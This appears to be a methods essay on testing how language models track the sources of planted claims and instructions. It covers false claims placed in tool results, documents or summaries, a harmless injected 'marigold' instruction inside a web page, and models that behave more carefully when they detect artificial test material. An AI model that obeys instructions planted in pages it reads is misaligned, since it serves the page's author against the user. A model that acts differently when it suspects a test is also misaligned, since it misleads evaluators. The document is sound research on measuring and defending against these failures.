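Take the question of which planet has the shortest day. The answer is Jupiter, and a plausible false claim is that it is Saturn. The test has six steps:

1. Ask the question by itself. Record the answer and how firmly the model holds it.
2. In a new conversation, give the model some ordinary work, such as summarising material about the solar system, and plant the claim in it. In different runs, the claim comes from the user, a document, a tool result or the model's own earlier words. Other runs plant the true claim about Jupiter in the same places.
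3. Give the model unrelated work, or have software replace the conversation so far with a summary. In some runs, do neither.
4. Ask which planet has the shortest day, without mentioning the claim or its source.
5. In a separate copy of the conversation, show the model the claim and ask whether it came from the user, the document, the tool, the model itself or nowhere in the conversation.
6. In another copy, warn the model that one source was unreliable and that it shouldn't use anything from it. Then repeat the question from step 4.

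The first step keeps researchers from blaming a claim for an error the model would have made anyway. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, GPT-5.4 gave the suggested wrong answer 21.4 percent of the time, but 10.1 percent of the time on questions it had answered correctly without the suggestion. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) points out that multiple-choice questions make it easy to match true and false claims, because a question with four options yields one true statement and three false ones. Such questions also let researchers measure firmness as the gap between the model's answer and the suggested one.

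Some questions should be about invented things, since a model may behave differently when it has no knowledge to compare with a claim. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models notice that several web pages all repeat one weak source. The researchers made up the subjects of all 100 scenarios and had GPT-5.5 confirm that it had no knowledge of them. They rejected about 40 percent of the first drafts after this and other checks.

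In the second step, the sources should differ only in who is speaking, which is hard to arrange. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, had Claude Opus 5 look up colour codes for made-up items, with the option of declining to answer. The model adopted a false code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool result contained it, and in none of 22 when an earlier assistant message did. This difference may reflect where the model expected to find the code more than deference to tools, because it nearly disappeared in a later experiment. Bronder told the model in advance to inspect two records and put them side by side in the final message, and the model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in ordinary text. A fair test should announce every source in the same way and vary their order.

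Researchers need two versions of the test for claims in the model's own words. In one, they insert the claim under the assistant's tag, though some models can detect that the text isn't their own. In the other, they get the model to write the claim itself, for example as a character's mistake in a short story.

### Delay, summaries and new evidence

A summary can lose a judgement that the model made correctly. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it identified 97 of 100 weakly sourced claims. They then had it summarise the pages and answer from the summary alone, and 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching the model's verdict to the summary reduced that number to 3. Researchers should therefore save each summary and check whether it kept the claim, the source or both.

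Even if the answer stays the same after summarising, the model may hold it more or less firmly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open models either a full list of coin tosses or just the number of heads and tails, then showed them *m* new tosses. They calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth:

weight = m × a / S

Here *a* is how strongly the old proportion of heads still affects the model's estimate, and *S* is how strongly the new proportion does. If a model sees 16 new tosses and the old evidence has four times their effect, the old evidence counts as 64 tosses. For an ideal reasoner, 64 old tosses count as 64 whether they are presented as a list or a summary. Across the nine models, they counted as 20 to 53 tosses as a list and 9 to 151 as a summary. An evaluation could look for a similar difference by adding new evidence about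 the planets to some copies of the conversation and measuring how much it takes to change the answer.

### Why the questions need separate copies

A source question can prompt a model to check something it would otherwise have ignored, as it did for many of the children who met Mr. Science. Asking the source question and the neutral question in separate copies of the model keeps them from affecting each other. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, used separate conversations in this way. They gave models two sources that disagreed, one with a better record of accuracy, and then swapped the records. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol both identified the more reliable source at least 99 percent of the time, so a test that asked only about the sources would have rated them equally. But swapping the records completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's choices and had no effect on Qwen's.

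The warning in step 6 is an opposition instruction, like the one in the witness experiments. Some copies should get the warning before they have answered, because a model may defend an answer it has already given. Others should get a warning about a source that didn't contain the claim. If this second warning works just as well, the model is responding to the warning itself rather than to where the claim came from.

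Asking a model again can also change its answer. Yao and colleagues included a second message that said only "Please give your final answer." Sending the same message would show how many answers change without a warning.

### Controls

| Control | What it detects |
|---|---|
| The claim never appears | Errors the model makes without any suggestion |
| The text mentions Saturn but doesn't say that it has the shortest day | Answers that become more likely just because the text names them |
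| Each claim comes from each source in turn | Easy or persuasive claims that happen to be paired with one source |
| Each claim has several wordings, and the answer options change order | Results that depend on one phrase or one letter |
| Each style of writing appears under each role tag | Models that judge the source by how the text sounds |

For the last control, researchers write each claim in a user's style and in a web page's style, then present both under the user tag and under the tool tag, which gives four versions. If changing only the tag changes whether the model adopts the claim, the model is using the tag. If changing only the style has that effect, a web page can imitate the user. With open models, researchers can use role probes to check whether the internal signal changes in the same way.

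LaunderBench shows that a model can easily appear to track sources when it is responding to their wording. In the main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 presented only 2 percent of weakly sourced claims as established. But the original source often sounded weak, for example because its author admitted to guessing. Jiao and colleagues then rewrote every page in the same neutral style, so that only the citations showed whether the pages shared one origin. Haiku now called 68 of 100 claims established when there was one origin and 75 when there were two. GPT-5.5 called 4 established when there was one origin and 93 when there were two, so it was clearly using the citations.

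Researchers who use a language model to write the planted documents need to read them. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes generated documents that included a named author nobody had asked for. Such a name can make a source seem more authoritative than the researchers intended.

### Planted instructions

The same design works for instructions if they are harmless, because the source is then the main reason to obey or ignore them. A web page could include an instruction to end the reply with the word "marigold" when the user has asked only for a summary. If the instruction were to reveal the user's passwords, the model might refuse because the request was dangerous, whoever had made it.

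One test places a request to add a particular word to the answer in a page the model reads, and has the user make the same request in other runs. A model that tracks sources will add the word when the request comes from the user and leave it out when it comes from the page. The score is therefore the rate at which the model adds the word for the user minus the rate at which it adds it for the page. A model that never adds the word scores zero, as does one that always adds it. In a control, the page only mentions the word, for example in a passage about gardening.

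Afterwards, researchers can ask the model who requested the word, or tell it to rewrite the summary and ignore requests from web pages. The results won't predict how often real attacks succeed, because a model may follow a harmless request even if it would refuse a harmful one.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers plant 200 false claims in web pages that a model reads through its browser tool. The model adopts 60 of them. When the pages don't contain the claims, it gives the same false answers to 12 of the questions. The excess due to planting is

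(60 − 12) / 200 = 24 percentage points.

After a warning that the web pages were unreliable, the model gives 25 of the false answers. Suppose the warning doesn't change the 12 errors in the runs without planted claims. The remaining excess is

(25 − 12) / 200 = 6.5 percentage points.

The warning therefore removed 35 of the 48 extra adoptions and left 13. With only 200 questions, the excess could plausibly be from about 18 to 30 percentage points without the warning and from about 3 to 10 with it.

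A model with no record of the source should either keep nearly all the claims or start doubting everything. If the tested model still accepts claims from the user and other documents as often as before, a missing record can't explain why it dropped 35 claims, though it could explain some of the 13 that remain.

If the model infers sources from cues that can be imitated, the warning should miss any claim the model mistook for the user's. Such mistakes could also explain some of the 13, in which case those claims should come mostly from pages written in a user's style.

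The large drop in adoption after the warning is consistent with the model having recorded where each claim came from but not using that record. To test this, researchers can replace the warning with a reminder to check each claim's source that doesn't mention reliability. If adoption falls almost as much, the model already had the information it needed to reject the claims.

If the model gave the claims too much weight, the reminder should have little effect. The effect of the warning should also depend on the stated reliability of the pages, so researchers can vary that figure, for example by telling the model that the pages are right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time.

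If compliance explains the result, a warning from the user should also cause a large drop, but a notice from the browser tool that the page is unreliable should have much less effect. The model should also have given up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones.

The source reports help narrow this down. Suppose that in separate copies, made before the warning, the model gives these sources for the 60 claims it adopted:

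| Source the model names | Adopted when planted | Also given when not planted | Still given after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page (correct) | 40 | 2 | 8 |
| User | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Its own knowledge | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 12 | 25 |

The model attributes 12 answers to its own knowledge, and it gives ten of them even without reading the claim. Those ten are ordinary mistakes, and the model may be right about where they came from. When it names the web page as the source, it usually drops the claim after the warning. This rules out a missing record for most of those claims, but not the other explanations that predict a correct source report. When it names the user, the warning has little effect, as expected if the model had misread the source.

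Of the 13 extra adoptions that remain after the warning, the model therefore credited 7 to the user and 6, correctly, to the page. For those 6, the model may still trust the page too much or may not have applied the warning. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, so a real test would need many more claims.

### Separating source memory from guessing

A model that answered "web page" to every source question would have been right about all 60 claims. To correct for guessing, researchers also need claims from other sources and claims the model has never seen. *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring* (Batchelder and Riefer, 1990) presents a way to separate memory for an item from memory for its source and from guessing.

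Suppose that a model has read some claims on web pages and others in the user's messages. It then sees these claims mixed with new ones, and labels each "page", "user" or "new". A simplified version of Batchelder and Riefer's model has four probabilities:

- *D* is the probability that the model recognises a claim it has read.
- *d* is the probability that it also knows the source of a claim it recognises.
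- *b* is the probability that it guesses it has read a claim it doesn't recognise.
- *g* is the probability that it guesses "page" when it has to guess a source.

There are three ways for a model to label a page's claim "page". It can recognise the claim and know its source, recognise it and guess the source, or not recognise it and guess both. Adding these up gives

P("page" | page) = Dd + D(1 − d)g + (1 − D)bg

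If the claim came from the user, the model can say "page" only by guessing the source:

P("page" | user) = D(1 − d)g + (1 − D)bg

For the label "user", *g* becomes 1 − *g*, and the term *Dd* belongs to the user's claims:

P("user" | page) = D(1 − d)(1 − g) + (1 − D)b(1 − g)

P("user" | user) = Dd + D(1 − d)(1 − g) + (1 − D)b(1 − g)

The model says "new" to a claim from either source with probability (1 − D)(1 − b). For claims that really are new, it can only guess:

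P("page" | new) = bg

P("user" | new) = b(1 − g)

P("new" | new) = 1 − b

Suppose the test has 100 claims of each kind, with these invented results:

| Where the claim came from | "Page" | "User" | "New" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 73 | 11 | 16 |
| User | 33 | 51 | 16 |
| New | 15 | 5 | 80 |

The model seems much better at identifying claims from pages. Of the claims it says it has read, it names the right source for 87 percent of those from pages (73 of 84) and only 61 percent of those from the user (51 of 84). The four probabilities show that this difference comes from guessing:

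- The model says it has read 20 of the 100 new claims, so b = 0.20.
- It labels 15 of those 20 "page", so g = 15 / 20 = 0.75.
- It calls 16 percent of the claims it has read new, so (1 − D) × 0.80 = 0.16 and D = 0.80.
- Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves Dd = 0.73 − 0.33 = 0.40, so d = 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50.

The model can identify the source of half the claims it recognises without guessing, whether they came from a page or the user. For the other half, it guesses "page" three times out of four, which is the only reason it scores higher on pages. Ranjan and colleagues found a similar bias toward "external" in their word-pair experiment.

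The full model allows these probabilities to differ between sources and between recognised and unrecognised claims. It has seven unknowns, but the table has only six independent numbers, so researchers have to assume that some of the unknowns are equal. A later version also allows for recognising that an item is new. *Source memory for advertisements* describes using that version on product claims labelled as coming from advertisements or from a testing organisation. The free software package *TreeBUGS* can fit this later version.

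The equations treat memory as all or nothing, but a person or a language model may have a vague sense of where something came from. Batchelder, Riefer and Hu (1994) defended the approach as a good approximation in *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring*, after the psychologist Kinchla criticised it. Researchers can check whether their conclusions depend on the all-or-nothing assumption by also analysing the results with signal detection theory, which treats memory as a matter of degree.

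A low *d* can mean that the source is missing from memory or just hard to retrieve. Symeonidou and Kuhlmann (2021), in *A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory*, had 146 students listen to words read by two speakers and then tested whether they remembered who had read each word. The first test showed the words in print, and the second played each word in both voices and had the students choose the original speaker. When the speakers sounded alike and each word had played twice, *d* rose from 0.48 to 0.86, so the students had stored many sources that they couldn't retrieve in the first test. A version for language models could show a claim in each of its possible original settings and ask which is the original. If the conversation were still in context, though, the model might only be matching the text.

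### Correcting stated confidence

Some companies don't give outsiders access to a model's answer probabilities, so researchers may have to ask the model how confident it is. Asking about a particular answer can raise the model's confidence in it. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of a model that has no information about a person called Kang Ji-hwan. Asked about each year separately, it might be 60 percent confident that he was born in 1980 and 60 percent confident that he was born in 1990. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B, the total confidence across competing answers tended to be higher for questions the model got wrong, which suggests that it was more suggestible where it had less information.

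Their correction compares the model's confidence in a claim with its confidence in distractors, which are alternative answers the model suggests itself:

corrected confidence = stated confidence / β

Here β is the total stated confidence in the claim and its distractors, or 1 if that total is less than 1. If the model is also 30 percent confident in 1985, β is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5, and its corrected confidence in 1980 is 40 percent. A small language model reduces the weight of distractors that repeat each other or don't contradict the claim. Researchers have to ask about each answer separately, because a model that sees them all together can make its percentages add up to 100.

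The complete method averages this result with how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. On a set of difficult factual questions, it reduced the average difference between GPT-4.1's confidence and its accuracy from 0.547 to 0.089, on a scale from 0 to 1. The correction alone reduced it to 0.164. Without access to token probabilities, the complete method reached 0.161 but was slightly worse than uncorrected token-based confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones (AUC 0.605 against 0.644). It is therefore better for judging a model's overall confidence than for picking out individual errors.

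For planted claims, researchers should correct the model's confidence ratings before and after planting the claim. Suppose a model's separate confidence ratings for Jupiter, Saturn, Neptune and Venus are 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent. These add up to 200, so its corrected confidence in Saturn is 60/200, or 30 percent. After it reads the claim about Saturn, the ratings are 70, 90, 30 and 10 percent. The total is still 200, so the corrected figure is now 45 percent. The model's stated confidence in Saturn has risen by 30 points, but its corrected confidence has risen by only 15. The method assumes that a question raises confidence in every answer by about the same factor. Planting a claim favours one answer, so the change in the corrected figure estimates that extra effect.

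### How the test can mislead

A model may answer the source question by finding the claim in text it can still see, as the models in Ranjan and colleagues' first experiment could. This is useful because an assistant can often reread a page, but it doesn't show that the model will consider the source when nobody asks, or that it will still know the source after software removes the page from its context. Researchers should report results for visible text, delayed questions and summaries separately. With open models, they can also swap the stored keys and values to test whether the model uses a record it made earlier.

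Models may also detect that the material is artificial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 13 of the 96 well-sourced claims in LaunderBench partly because the pages' web addresses ended in ".example", which is reserved for illustrations. Bronder's items had names like "fixture-case274263-1", which no ordinary customer would use. A model that detects a test may check its sources more carefully than usual and appear safer than it is. Researchers can use realistic names and addresses in a closed environment, then repeat some trials with obviously artificial ones to see whether the results change.

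The baseline can shift during a study. When Bronder repeated the tool-result experiment four days later, Claude Opus 5 adopted the false code in 7 of 24 trials, down from 14. Chance could explain the difference, but so could an unannounced change to the service. Researchers should therefore mix all the conditions, including runs without planted claims, and run them over the same period. They should also repeat the neutral question to measure how often the model changes its answer without a planted claim. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* did not report how often models switched to the chosen wrong option without a suggestion, so a low adoption rate, such as Claude's 1.3 percent for answers attributed to another AI, may just be ordinary variation.

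If a test counts only the false claims a model accepts, a model that rejects every claim gets the best score. Jiao and colleagues instead subtract the share of weakly sourced claims a model accepts from the share of well-sourced claims it accepts, so a model that rejects everything scores zero. GPT-4o-mini accepted nearly all claims of both kinds and scored 0.03, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 92 percent of the well-sourced claims and none of the weakly sourced ones, for a score of 0.92.

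Tests of warnings and labels should also check whether the model still accepts true claims. In one of Bronder's conditions, the tool result came with extra information, including a note that nobody had checked the record. The model adopted false codes about as often as before (15 of 24 trials), but it accepted true ones in only 3 of 12 trials, down from 11. A model should accept fewer true claims from a source after learning that the source is unreliable, so it's best to compare how often it accepts true claims from sources the warning didn't mention. If the warning in the worked example had also cut the model's acceptance of the user's true claims from 180 of 200 to 110, general distrust could explain much of the fall in false answers from 60 to 25.
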